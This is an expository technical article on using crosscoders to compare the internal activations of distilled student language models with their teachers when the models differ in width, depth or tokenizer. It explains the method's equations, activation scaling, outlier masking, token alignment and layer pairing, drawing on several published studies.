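# Crosscoders across models of different width, depth and architecture

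## What a crosscoder is and why a student and its teacher are hard to compare

A crosscoder is a tool for comparing the insides of two or more neural networks. It is a shared dictionary of features, learned from the networks' internal activity as they process the same text. Each feature has a single strength at a given point in the text but a separate direction in each network, so a researcher can see how each network represents the same feature. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced the method in October 2024. Since then, researchers have mostly used it to study how further training changes a language model internally. Networks that differ in size or design are harder to compare. Such pairs are common because developers often train a small model to imitate a larger one, a practice known as distillation.

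### Activations, features and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that each work on the output of the layer before. At each layer, every token has a vector of numbers called its activation. The number of coordinates in that vector is the model's width, or hidden dimension. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studies a pair of models that will serve as a running example. The smaller, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, has a width of 1,536, and the larger, Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, has a width of 3,584.

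The width stays the same from the bottom of a transformer to the top, because a layer doesn't replace the vector it receives. It computes an update and adds it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Here attention moves information between tokens, the MLP (a small feed-forward network) works on each token separately, and $h'_\ell$ is the vector after attention's output is added. The running vector is called the residual stream, and crosscoders usually take their activations from it.

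A single coordinate of the residual stream seldom means anything by itself. Researchers usually assume, as *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) spells out, that a model represents a feature of its input as a direction in activation space. The feature "this text is in French" would correspond to some vector $\phi$, and the activation on a token would be roughly a weighted sum of feature vectors, $h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$, where $\alpha_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ on that token.

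There seem to be many more such features than coordinates. A space of 1,536 dimensions has room for at most 1,536 directions at right angles to one another, so with more features than that, some directions must overlap, as the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains. A reading of one feature then includes a little of its neighbours. This interference is tolerable as long as features are sparse, meaning that only a few are present on any one token, because overlapping features then rarely occur together. Representing more features than dimensions in this way is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* demonstrated it in very small networks. For large language models it is still a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress, though most of the methods below assume it.

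### The sparse autoencoder

If activations are sums of a few directions out of a long list, one can try to recover the list. A sparse autoencoder does this for one model at one layer. An encoder turns the activation into a code $z$ with one entry per feature, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from the code:

$$z = \sigma(W h + b), \qquad \hat h = D z.$$

(Many versions add a constant vector to $\hat h$.) Column $j$ of $D$ is the decoder direction of feature $j$, the vector that the feature adds to the rebuilt activation. Training uses a large set of unlabeled activations and adjusts $W$, $b$ and $D$ to bring $\hat h$ close to $h$ while keeping most entries of $z$ at zero. Without that restriction, a dictionary with more features than coordinates could trivially copy $h$ one coordinate at a time.

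There are two common ways to enforce sparsity. The L1 rule adds the sum of the feature strengths, multiplied by a constant, to the loss, so every active feature increases the loss. This also pushes down the strengths of features that should be active. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) replaces the penalty with a limit on the number of active features. From a batch of $n$ tokens, BatchTopK keeps the $n \times k$ largest strengths and sets all others to zero. A token then gets $k$ features on average, but in one of the paper's dictionaries some tokens used a single feature and others more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule, so that a token's code no longer depends on the other tokens in its batch.

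Two sparse autoencoder training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce quite different dictionaries. According to Barez and colleagues, often fewer than half of the features recur. Someone who trained one dictionary per model and then tried to match them up therefore couldn't easily tell a difference between the models from an accident of training.

### One code for several models

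Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, avoid the matching step by training a single dictionary on everything at once. Run $M$ models on the same text and let $h_m$ be the activation of model $m$ on a given token. In the notation of Yu and colleagues, the crosscoder computes

$$z = \sigma\Big(\sum_{m=1}^{M} W_m h_m + b\Big), \qquad \hat h_m = D_m z,$$

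and training minimises the sum of the reconstruction errors,

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \lVert h_m - \hat h_m \rVert_2^2,$$

under a sparsity rule on $z$. Each model has its own encoder $W_m$ and its own decoder $D_m$, but there is only one $z$, the shared code.

The shapes of these matrices let the method work across models of different width. With $F$ features in the dictionary and a width of $n_m$ in model $m$, $W_m$ has $F$ rows and $n_m$ columns, so each product $W_m h_m$ has length $F$ whatever the model's width, and the products can be added. In decoding, $D_m$ has $n_m$ rows, so it returns a vector of the right length for its model. Yu and colleagues found a feature that fires on the word "Wait" in reasoning text. If such a feature has strength 3 on some token, it adds three times a vector of 1,536 numbers to the small model's rebuilt activation and three times a vector of 3,584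 numbers to the large model's. The two vectors needn't resemble each other; they belong to one feature because the same entry of the code scales both.

A crosscoder can also be seen as an ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on the models' activations, joined end to end into one long vector. Yu and colleagues gave their crosscoder three models: the small model before distillation, the same model after it, and the teacher. With the Skywork teacher, the joined vector has $1{,}536 + 1{,}536 + 3{,}584 = 6{,}656$ coordinates, which their dictionary of 32,768 features describes with about 50 active features per token. The three activation vectors don't need to have the same length.

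Both sparsity rules carry over with a small change. The L1 penalty becomes

$$\lambda \sum_j z_j \sum_m \lVert d_{mj} \rVert_2,$$

where $d_{mj}$ is the decoder direction of feature $j$ in model $m$, so a feature pays separately for every model it writes to. BatchTopK ranks features by the same product of strength and summed decoder length, and keeps the top of the ranking. The choice is not a technicality. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that the L1 penalty can make a feature look as if it belonged to one model when both have it, and recommended BatchTopK. Yu and colleagues followed them.

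To judge whether the dictionary describes a model at all, researchers report the variance explained. For model $m$ it is

$$1 - \frac{\sum_x \lVert h_m(x) - \hat h_m(x) \rVert_2^2}{\sum_x \lVert h_m(x) - \bar h_m \rVert_2^2},$$

where $x$ runs over tokens outside the training data and $\bar h_m$ is the model's average activation. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction; 0 means the dictionary does no better than answering with the average every time. It pays to compute this for each model separately. With a teacher of the student's own width, Yu and colleagues got about 0.81 for all three models. With two teachers of width 3,584 the students stayed at 0.81 to 0.82, while the teachers came out at 0.767 and 0.755.

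The wider model does somewhat worse, but the reason isn't clear from those numbers. A wider model may have more to describe. Two of the three terms in the loss also come from students with nearly identical activations, which alone could bias the dictionary towards them.

### The easy case: a model and its own fine-tune

Lindsey and colleagues presented crosscoders as a research update and asked readers to treat the results as preliminary. They were originally concerned mostly with single models, in which the same feature can persist through many layers and clutter the analysis with duplicates. Comparing models was a second application, motivated partly by safety. Software engineers review the changes to a program instead of rereading all of it, and one might like to audit a new model the same way.

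The main test compared Claude 3 Sonnet with the base model from which Anthropic had fine-tuned it. The one million features of a crosscoder trained on the middle layer of both models fell into three clear groups. Between four and five thousand features were specific to each model, and both models shared the rest. For nearly all of the shared features, the two decoder directions were almost the same. Minder and colleagues later made the same kind of comparison between the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B, at layer 13 of each. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, applied the method to smaller models resembling Claude 3 Sonnet and to a model with a planted backdoor. *SharedSAE* (2026) still describes crosscoders as the standard tool for comparing a model with its own fine-tune.

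A base model and its fine-tuned version are easier to compare because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and usually changes them little. The two models split text into the same tokens and have the same width and number of layers, so layer 13 of one corresponds to layer 13 of the other. Their coordinates also correspond, so it makes sense to ask whether two decoder directions point the same way. That question has no meaning when one vector has 1,536 numbers and the other has 3,584.

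In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) observed that nobody had shown the method was useful in practice outside this setting. They trained crosscoders on models from different families, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They call this the first application across architectures, which is fair if it means a worked-out comparison. Lindsey and colleagues had already trained one crosscoder on ten layers from each of three model sizes, but reported only a single early result from it.

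### Students and teachers

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) traces the idea to Buciluă and colleagues, who in 2006 fitted a compact model to the predictions of a large ensemble. The classic recipe comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). A classifier assigns a probability to every possible answer, and a language model does so for every possible next token. Dividing the scores by a number $T$, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities flattens the distribution, which makes the teacher's ranking of the wrong answers more visible. The student learns both to match these flattened probabilities, called soft targets, at the same temperature and to predict the correct answer, using a weighted average of the two objectives.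 The gradients from the soft targets shrink as $1/T^2$, so the recipe multiplies them by $T^2$ to keep the two objectives in balance. After training, the student runs at a temperature of 1.

Yu and colleagues examined a newer variant, on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own solutions and the teacher scores every token. Training then moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's.

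In both versions the loss depends only on outputs. Some methods, such as the early example FitNets, do train the student's hidden layers to match the teacher's, but ordinary distillation does not constrain how the student arrives at its answers. A student can agree with its teacher on most tokens and still have a residual stream laid out quite differently. This makes the two difficult to compare in several ways.

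The most basic difficulty is that the two models don't share coordinates. The student's activation has 1,536 numbers and the teacher's has 3,584, so one can't be subtracted from the other. Padding the shorter vector with zeros would not help, because the coordinates of a residual stream have no fixed meaning. Suppose we choose any rotation $R$, replace every activation $h$ by $Rh$, and replace every matrix $A$ that reads from the stream by $AR^\top$. Then $AR^\top R h = A h$, and if we also rotate the matrices that write to the stream, the model computes what it did before (leaving aside some details of normalisation). Two networks trained from separate random starts would therefore share no coordinates even if their widths were equal. A crosscoder addresses this, at least in principle, by giving each model its own encoder into the shared code and its own decoder out of it.

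Differences in depth are harder to handle. The student and teacher in the running example happen to have 28 layers each. But in another pair that Yu and colleagues studied, Qwen3-1.7B-Base has 28 layers and a further-trained version of Qwen3-4B-Base has 36, and it isn't obvious which layer of the larger model corresponds to layer 14 of the smaller. The crosscoder's equations don't determine which layers to pair, because they accept whatever vectors the researcher supplies. If the layers are badly matched, an apparent difference between the models could really be a difference between an earlier and a later stage of processing. Lindsey and colleagues foresaw this problem and suggested letting the crosscoder read many layers of each model.

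The sum $\sum_m W_m h_m$ also requires all its activations to come from the same piece of text. A student and teacher from one model family normally share a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so they meet this condition automatically. The condition often fails for models from different families. If one model treats a word as a single token and the other as two, the second model has an extra activation vector with no natural counterpart in the first. Jiralerspong and Bricken had to align stretches of text between Llama and Qwen before they could train their crosscoder.

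Training can run despite these obstacles, but the resulting crosscoder may not align the two models. Half of its features could write only to the student and the other half only to the teacher. With enough active features, such a dictionary could reconstruct both models well, but it would amount to two separate sparse autoencoders. The limit on active features discourages this, because one feature that serves both models counts less towards the limit than two separate features. But the same pressure biases crosscoders towards shared features, and may merge student and teacher features that only roughly coincide.

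It is also uncertain how much a student and its teacher have in common to align. Barez and colleagues find decent support for the view that different networks arrive at similar algorithms, but much weaker support for the view that their internal representations converge. So when a student and teacher differ in width, depth and perhaps tokenizer, variance explained can't show by itself whether the features that one dictionary assigns to both are really the same, or whether those it assigns only to the teacher are really missing from the student.

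## Preparing activations from models with different widths and tokenizers

Width is the easiest difference between a student and its teacher to handle, because each model has its own encoder and decoder sized to its width, and only the number of features is the same for both. The shapes below are for the running example, which has a 1,536-wide student, a 3,584-wide teacher and a dictionary of 32,768 features.

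| | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Activation $h$ | 1,536 | 3,584 |
| Encoder $W$ (rows × columns) | 32,768 × 1,536 | 32,768 × 3,584 |
| Encoder output $Wh$ | 32,768 | 32,768 |
| Decoder $D$ (rows × columns) | 1,536 × 32,768 | 3,584 × 32,768 |
| Rebuilt activation $\hat h$ | 1,536 | 3,584 |
| Numbers in both matrices | 100.7 million | 234.9 million |

The wider model only needs larger encoder and decoder matrices. This also holds for the crosscoders of Jiralerspong and Bricken, which average the two encoder outputs instead of adding them. The dictionary is also smaller relative to the wider model's width, since 32,768 features are 21 times the student's width but only 9 times the teacher's. This could be another reason why Yu and colleagues reconstructed the activations of their wide teachers less well than those of their students.

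A shared space can lose information if it is narrower than a model's activations. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026) connected five language models through a dense shared space of 3,072 coordinates. Four of the models were at most 3,072 wide, and a round trip through the shared space preserved about 99% of the variance in their normalised activations. For OLMo-2-7B, which is 4,096 wide, it preserved 77%, probably because the shared space is too narrow for its activations. A crosscoder's code is much longer than either model's activation, so it doesn't have this bottleneck. It is limited instead by the number of features that may be active on a token, which is about 50 in the dictionaries of Yu and colleagues.

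### Keeping one model from dominating the loss

Width does affect training, because the loss adds up squared errors over coordinates and a wider model has more of them. Rearranging the definition of variance explained (VE) shows by how much. Let $V_m$ be the total variance of model $m$, meaning the variances of all its coordinates added together. The model's average error is then $V_m(1-\mathrm{VE}_m)$, and the loss for a student $S$ and a teacher $T$ is

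$$\mathcal{L} = V_S\,(1-\mathrm{VE}_S) + V_T\,(1-\mathrm{VE}_T).$$

Each model's total variance acts as its weight in the loss. If every coordinate in both models has a variance of 1, then $V_S = 1{,}536$ and $V_T = 3{,}584$. If the dictionary leaves a fifth of each model's variance unexplained, the student contributes 307 to the loss and the teacher 717. Explaining one more percentage point of the teacher's variance lowers the loss as much as explaining $3{,}584/1{,}536 = 2.33$ more points of the student's. With a limited number of active features, training would favour those that help reconstruct the teacher's activations.

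Real activations don't have unit variance, and two models can differ much more in activation scale than in width. *SharedSAE* describes a dictionary trained on four models of one to two billion parameters, from Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma. Their typical activation lengths differ by three orders of magnitude. Because the loss squares errors, one model's errors could count up to a million times as much as another's. Gemma, the model with the extreme scale, is the narrowest of the four, with 1,152 coordinates against 2,048 for the others.

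Scale also matters on the encoder side, because larger activations tend to produce larger encoder outputs, which have more influence on which features the sparsity rule keeps. The ablations in *SharedSAE* show this effect separately from the effect on the loss, since its loss already measures each model's error relative to the scale of that model's activations. Its dictionary isn't quite a crosscoder, because each model has its own code and the method adds the codes to choose the active features. Without any correction, Gemma supplied 93% of the total used to choose features, Qwen 7%, and the other two models almost nothing. Reconstruction suffered less than those shares suggest. Gemma kept about 96% of the variance explained by a dictionary of its own, and the other three models kept 90 to 92%.

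Two remedies are in use for crosscoders. Yu and colleagues subtract each model's average activation $\mu_m$ and divide by a single number $s_m$:

$$\tilde h_m = \frac{h_m-\mu_m}{s_m}, \qquad s_m^2 = \text{average of } \lVert h_m-\mu_m\rVert_2^2.$$

This sets the total variance of every model to 1, whatever its width. The weights $V_m$ disappear from the loss, which becomes the sum of the models' unexplained fractions of variance. Because $s_m$ is one number for the whole vector, the scaling preserves angles and relative lengths within a model. Before steering, a decoder direction learned on scaled activations must be multiplied by $s_m$ to return it to the model's original scale.

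Jiralerspong and Bricken work with the length, or norm, of the activation vectors. They multiply each model's activations by a constant so that the median norm comes out at

$$\sqrt{\frac{d_1+d_2}{2}},$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the two widths. The formula makes sense if one remembers that a vector of $d$ coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1, has a norm of about $\sqrt d$. One of their comparisons paired DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which is 4,096 wide, with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which is 2,880 wide. At unit variance the typical norms would be 64 and 54. The rule puts both at $\sqrt{3{,}488} \approx 59$, the norm one would expect at the average of the two squared lengths. For the running example the target would be about 51.

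Giving both models the same target balances them. The target's absolute size matters little under BatchTopK, but it would matter under the L1 rule, because doubling every activation would quadruple the error but only double the penalty. The same penalty constant would then produce less sparsity.

The two remedies balance the models slightly differently. Jiralerspong and Bricken describe no centring step, and without one a model's norm includes its average activation. This average is the same on every token, so a constant vector in the decoder can supply it. If the average accounted for half of one model's squared length, the other half would be variance, and the model would get half the weight of one whose average was zero. The recipe of Yu and colleagues is cleaner in this respect. The median has the advantage of resisting outliers.

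Kim and colleagues normalise more aggressively. They give every coordinate a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then apply whitening, a linear map that removes the correlations between coordinates. They estimate the map from about 200,000 activations per model. Whitening stretches the directions in which a model's activations vary little, and they add a small constant to the variances to limit this. In a crosscoder, whitening would change which directions are worth representing with a feature, whereas a single scaling factor doesn't. It would also bring back a weighting by width close to the 2.33 above, unless the researcher divided each model's error by its width.

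Equal weight may not be the right choice. It treats a tenth of the student's variance as being as important as a tenth of the teacher's, although the teacher may have more to describe. Scaling the inputs also doesn't guarantee that each model influences the code equally. *SharedSAE* scaled the activations of its four models to the same size, but the models' shares in the choice of features still ranged from 7% to 40%. Width also affects the scores that assign features to models, and Yu and colleagues correct for that separately.

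### Outlier activations

A single scaling factor works well only if most tokens have activations of similar size. In many transformers, a few tokens have much larger activations than the rest. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces these "massive activations" to one or two early layers that add enormous values to a few coordinates of those tokens. Later layers add much smaller updates, so the values stay in the residual stream until layers near the end cancel them. In Qwen3-8B, one of the models that Jiralerspong and Bricken compared, the massive activations appear in the 7th layer and disappear in the last two of 36. A crosscoder trained on a middle layer therefore gets them at full size.

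The affected tokens are almost always the first token of the text or delimiters such as full stops and line breaks. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention acts on it as a fixed linear map. According to Sun and colleagues, this map pushes the token's vector towards a particular direction, and an early feed-forward network then amplifies it roughly in proportion to the square of its alignment with that direction. Which token comes first hardly matters. When they tried every token in the vocabulary in first position, 98.4% produced massive activations in Qwen2.5-7B and 99.93% in Qwen3-8B.

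Activations with unusually large norms are a problem for a crosscoder because squared error magnifies their influence. Jiralerspong and Bricken found Qwen activations with norms up to ten times the median, especially at the first position. A vector ten times as long has a hundred times the squared length. If one token in a sequence of 512 had such a norm and the rest had the median norm, it would account for 16% of the sequence's total squared length. Reconstructing that token's vector would greatly reduce the loss, even though the vector is nearly the same in every text. It would also raise variance explained without the dictionary describing ordinary tokens any better.

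They mask outliers by computing the median norm in each training batch and leaving out of the loss any activation whose norm is more than twice the median. This loses little information at the first position, since the affected vectors point in almost the same direction whatever the text. However, a cutoff of twice the median is strict when the worst outliers are ten times the median, and it may remove ordinary tokens that happen to have large norms.

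The order of the steps also matters, because outliers still in the data inflate a scaling factor computed from the variance, which counts them at their squared size. The inflated factor shrinks all of that model's ordinary activations, giving the model too little weight on the tokens of interest. Outliers barely change the median. Yu and colleagues, whose factor depends on the variance, left the first position of each sequence out of their feature statistics, so 511 of every 512 tokens counted.

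How much of this preparation a researcher needs depends on the models and the layer. *SharedSAE* reports that at about 85% of the models' depth, no tokens had activations more than eight times the median size. At middle depth, there were none in three of the models and 0.015% in Qwen. These figures may be too low, because the method skips special tokens, which in some models include the first token, a marker for the start of the text.

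### Matching tokens when the tokenizers differ

Activations from models with different tokenizers must be matched by text before training. Jiralerspong and Bricken match them with an algorithm that moves through both token sequences at once and compares the text their tokens represent.

1. Skip any special token or pure white space in either sequence.
2. Turn the current token of each model back into text. If the two texts are equal, keep both activations as a pair and move on by one token in each sequence.
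3. If they differ, open a window on each sequence, starting at the current token. Add the next token to the window whose text is shorter, and compare again.
4. Repeat until the two windows contain the same text. Keep one activation from each, that of the window's last token, and continue after the windows.
5. If neither window can grow any further, stop and keep the pairs found so far.

Their example is the year 1989, which model A tokenizes as "1989" and model B as "198" and "9". The algorithm first compares "1989" with "198", which don't match. Because model B's text is shorter, the algorithm extends model B's window to "198" + "9", and the texts match. It then drops model B's activation on "198" and pairs its activation on "9" with model A's activation on "1989".

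Sometimes both windows have to grow. Suppose one tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "unh" and "appiness", and the other into "un", "happi" and "ness". The second window grows to "unhappi", then the first grows to "unhappiness", and then the second does too, so the five activations become one pair.

The last token is kept because a token's activation in these models can depend on that token and earlier ones, but not on later ones. When model B processes "198", it doesn't yet have the final digit, and the number could still be 1984 or just 198. Model B has access to the same text as model A at "1989" only when it reaches the "9". At that point, both models are also predicting what follows the year.

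The match is still imperfect. Model A's activation is at a token for the whole year, while model B's is at a single digit and has to get the other digits from earlier positions through attention. Jiralerspong and Bricken only hope that the last activation captures the whole window. Some apparent differences between two models could therefore come from how their tokenizers split text.

Kim and colleagues instead look for positions in the raw text where every tokenizer has a boundary, and take each model's activation on the token that ends there. The windows above also close at shared boundaries, but with this method only the positions inside a difficult passage are lost. Shared boundaries are plentiful, and Kim and colleagues found that at least 99.8% of those shared by a group of models were also boundaries for one further tokenizer. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with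 Scale* (2026), which compares individual neurons, pools the activations of all the tokens between two shared boundaries. Pooling keeps some information from every token, but it mixes activations computed from different amounts of text.

### How often the matching fails, and what it leaves out

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested their algorithm on 1,000 texts for each pair of models, using a mixture of web pages and chatbot conversations. The algorithm reached the end of the text in over 99% of cases.

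| | Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Texts matched to the end | 992 (99.2%) | 991 (99.1%) |
| Failures | 8 | 9 |
| … in conversations | 7 | 7 |
| … with special characters | 6 | 8 |
| … with emoji | 1 | 4 |
| … partly or wholly in another language than English | 2 | 4 |

Curly quotation marks, arrows and box-drawing characters caused much of the trouble in matching tokens between the models. Many tokenizers work on bytes, and a rare character takes up several bytes, so a token may contain only part of a character. That part decodes to a placeholder symbol, which matches nothing in the other model until the character is complete.

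These rates count texts, and a matched text can still lose many tokens inside its windows. *SharedSAE* reports token-level figures for a version of the algorithm that matches four tokenizers at once and fails when a window exceeds 16 tokens. On four million windows of English educational web text, 93% of the matches were between single tokens. The kept positions made up 91% to 93% of each model's tokens. Special tokens and white space made up 2 to 3% of the total, and most of the remainder, roughly 4 to 7%, was tokens inside longer windows. Failures accounted for only 0.05%. There were nine in 11,505 passages: five Khmer phrases, a Hebrew word, a Lao name and two 17-digit strings from document identifiers. The digit strings failed because Qwen3 and Gemma use one token per digit, so each string exceeded the 16-token limit.

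So the algorithm discards little text, but the text it discards is far from random. Qwen3 uses one token per digit, so it splits "1989" into four tokens. If the other tokenizer encodes the year as a single token, the algorithm keeps at most the last of the four. Activations from the middle of long numbers therefore seldom reach the crosscoder, which is a drawback when the models are trained for mathematics. When the algorithm fails partway through a text, it also discards the rest, so the late turns of conversations with emoji or unusual punctuation are underrepresented in the data.

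The special tokens may be the more serious loss. In a chat model they mark where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, and some features are active mainly there. Minder and colleagues, who compared a chat model with its base version, list the percentage of activations that fall on such template tokens for individual chat-specific features. They describe one feature as active particularly at template boundaries. A crosscoder trained only on matched text would have little chance of finding a feature like that. Measuring variance explained only at matched positions, as *SharedSAE* does, wouldn't reveal the gap.

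Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that the failures don't prevent discovery, because the same features occur in text that does match, and 100 million pairs offer plenty of examples. This is convincing for broad features, such as a political leaning that shows up in many contexts. The argument is weaker for features tied to a script, to digits or to the format of a conversation, because the missing tokens are the ones where those features would have appeared.

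If a student and teacher share a tokenizer, their token positions already line up and need no matching. On-policy distillation almost requires a shared tokenizer, because the teacher has to score each token the student generates. Yu and colleagues' models shared one, so they could cut their 400 million training tokens into sequences of 512 and run every model in a crosscoder on the same sequences, with each position holding the same token in the student and the teacher. Half of that data was reasoning text in the chat format, including the markers between turns, and some of the features they found were for turn boundaries. A teacher that only supplies training text can have a different tokenizer from the student, so a distilled pair can still require matching. Running both tokenizers on a sample of the data and comparing the results is enough to tell whether it does.

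## Choosing which layer of one model to pair with which layer of the other

Besides scaling the activations and matching them token by token, the researcher has to choose which layers they come from. The two Qwen3 models that Yu and colleagues studied, a student with 28 layers and a teacher with 36, have 28 × 36 = 1,008 possible layer pairs. Jiralerspong and Bricken took about a day to train each of their crosscoders on one H100 GPU. At that rate, trying every pair on one GPU would take almost three years.

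The simplest rule pairs layers with the same number. That works for a model and its own fine-tune, but here layer 14 is halfway through the student and only 39% of the way through the teacher. Pairing by relative depth corrects for this. If the student has $L_S$ layers and the teacher $L_T$, the partner of student layer $\ell_S$ is the teacher layer nearest to

$$\ell_T = \ell_S\,\frac{L_T}{L_S},$$

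which gives $14 \times 36/28 = 18$. One could also count back from the output. Layer 14 of the student comes 14 layers before its last, which would pair it with layer 22 of the teacher. All three rules agree if the models are equally deep, as in the running example.

The researcher can instead compute a similarity score for many layer pairs on a sample of text and keep the highest-scoring pair. This is practical because scoring a pair takes far less compute than training a crosscoder on it.

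### The layers that published crosscoders used

Most crosscoders so far have compared models of equal depth, where the obvious choice is to pair layers with the same number. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) compares two small models with different architectures, an ordinary transformer and a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some of a layer's feed-forward networks. Both models have five layers, and the crosscoder uses the third layer of each.

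| Study | Models | Layers paired | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minder and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 13 of 26 and 13 of 26 | 50% and 50% |
| Chaudhari and colleagues | Ordinary transformer and mixture of experts | 3 of 5 and 3 of 5 | 60% and 60% |
| Yu and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and 7B teachers | 15 of 28 and 15 of 28 | 54% and 54% |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B | 15 of 28 and 19 of 36 | 54% and 53% |
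| Jiralerspong and Bricken | GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 12 of 24 and 16 of 36 | 50% and 44% |

Yu and colleagues call their layers blocks 14 and 18, counting from 0, so block 14 is the fifteenth block. It is easy to be off by one, because some software counts the input embedding as layer 0. The Qwen3 layers they pair are at almost exactly the same relative depth.

The layers that Jiralerspong and Bricken paired are not quite at the same relative depth. They paired layer 12 of GPT-OSS-20B with layer 16 of the DeepSeek model, where layer 18 would have matched. The difference in relative depth is 6 percentage points, or 7 if they too count layers from 0. They describe both simply as middle layers, as they do their Llama and Qwen layers. Neither they nor Yu and colleagues mention trying other pairs when they describe the training. The middle layer therefore looks like a convention,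 and the case for matching relative depth has to come from work that didn't use crosscoders.

### Nearest neighbours in 24 models

The broadest evidence comes from *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025), which compared 24 open models from five developers, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Its measure compares activations only with other activations from the same layer, so the models' different coordinates don't matter.

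Run a set $D$ of texts through a model and record one layer's activation on the last token of each text. For a given text $x$, find the $k$ other texts whose activations are closest to its own by cosine distance. Call this set $N_f(x)$ for a layer $f$ of one model and $N_g(x)$ for a layer $g$ of another. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average fraction of neighbours that the two layers have in common:

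$$\mathcal{M}_k(f,g) = \frac{1}{k\,|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\bigl|N_f(x)\cap N_g(x)\bigr|.$$

Wolfram and Schein used 2,048 web texts and $k = 10$, so two unrelated layers would score about $10/2{,}047 \approx 0.005$ by chance. For one text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of the ten neighbours, a score of 0.7. Layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma shared six, but layers 10 and 30 of Llama shared none. So the neighbours change a good deal between layers of one model, and a layer can share more of them with a layer of another company's model than with a later layer of its own.

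Scoring every layer of one model against every layer of the other gives a matrix, with 32 rows and 42 columns for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Wolfram and Schein found that high scores ran along the diagonal, from the pair of first layers to the pair of last layers. A layer's best match was usually at about the same relative depth in the other model, and no pair of models they tested departed far from this pattern. The pattern also appeared for Falcon Mamba 7B, which isn't a transformer.

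To test the pattern they first had to define a diagonal for a matrix that isn't square. If the deeper model has $n$ layers and the shallower $m$, their diagonal contains every pair of layer $i$ of the deeper model and layer $j$ of the shallower with

$$j \le i \le j + (n-m).$$

Wolfram and Schein then compared the average score inside this band with the average outside it. To test the difference, they copied random 5 × 5 blocks of the matrix into a scrambled matrix of the same size, which keeps neighbouring cells similar but destroys any diagonal. Their p-value is the share of 100,000 scrambled matrices in which the band stood out at least as much as in the real one. The largest p-value for any pair of models was 0.00484, or 0.0154 with 10 × 10 blocks. An ordinary t-test would exaggerate the significance because it treats the cells as independent, when all the cells in a row depend on the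 same layer's activations and neighbouring layers are alike.

This is strong evidence that depth matters, but weaker evidence for relative depth. The band is wide when the models differ in depth. For a 28-layer student and a 36-layer teacher, it pairs student layer 14 with every teacher layer from 14 to 22. Matching by layer number would give teacher layer 14, and counting back from the output would give layer 22. Both fall within the band, as does the relative-depth match, so the test can't distinguish the three rules. The correspondence can also be loose. In the climbing text example, layer 10 of Llama is 31% of the way through its model, while layer 20 of Gemma is 48% of the way through. The support for relative depth itself comes from the positions of the best matches, which Wolfram and Schein plot but don't test separately.

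Only a few of these comparisons involve a student and its teacher. Meta trained Llama 3.2 1B and 3B partly on the output probabilities of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and all four are in the collection. The diagonal was significant for those pairs, as it was for the others. These pairs are a favourable case because Meta made the two small models by pruning the 8B model, so they inherited some of its weights.

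### Predicting a deep model from a shallow one

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) arrived at relative depth while studying a different question, whether a deeper model uses its extra layers for new kinds of computation or for the same computation in smaller steps. If the extra layers did something new, their activations should be hard to predict from a shallow model's activations.

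They took Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has the same width and depth as the student in the running example, and Qwen 2.5 14B. With 28 and 48 layers, the two models have 1,344 layer pairs, and for each pair they trained a linear map $f_{\ell m}$ from layer $m$ of the small model to layer $\ell$ of the large one. They measured the relative error,

$$\frac{\lVert h^{14\mathrm{B}}_{\ell} - f_{\ell m}(h^{1.5\mathrm{B}}_{m})\rVert_2}{\lVert h^{14\mathrm{B}}_{\ell}\rVert_2},$$

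which is 0 for a perfect prediction and 1 if the map does no better than predicting a vector of zeros. Some stretches of layers were easier to predict than others, but the error was lowest along the diagonal, where the relative depths agree. Csordás and colleagues read this as a sign that the large model is more likely a stretched-out version of the small one than a model that computes entirely new things.

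This test suits a crosscoder better than shared neighbours do, since a crosscoder also reads activations through linear maps. But the experiment covers only one pair of models. Its error is relative to the activation's length, not its variance, so a large constant component, such as the average activation discussed earlier, can make a prediction look good. A low error also doesn't rule out new computation that accounts for a small part of the vector's length, which is what someone searching for teacher-only features hopes to find.

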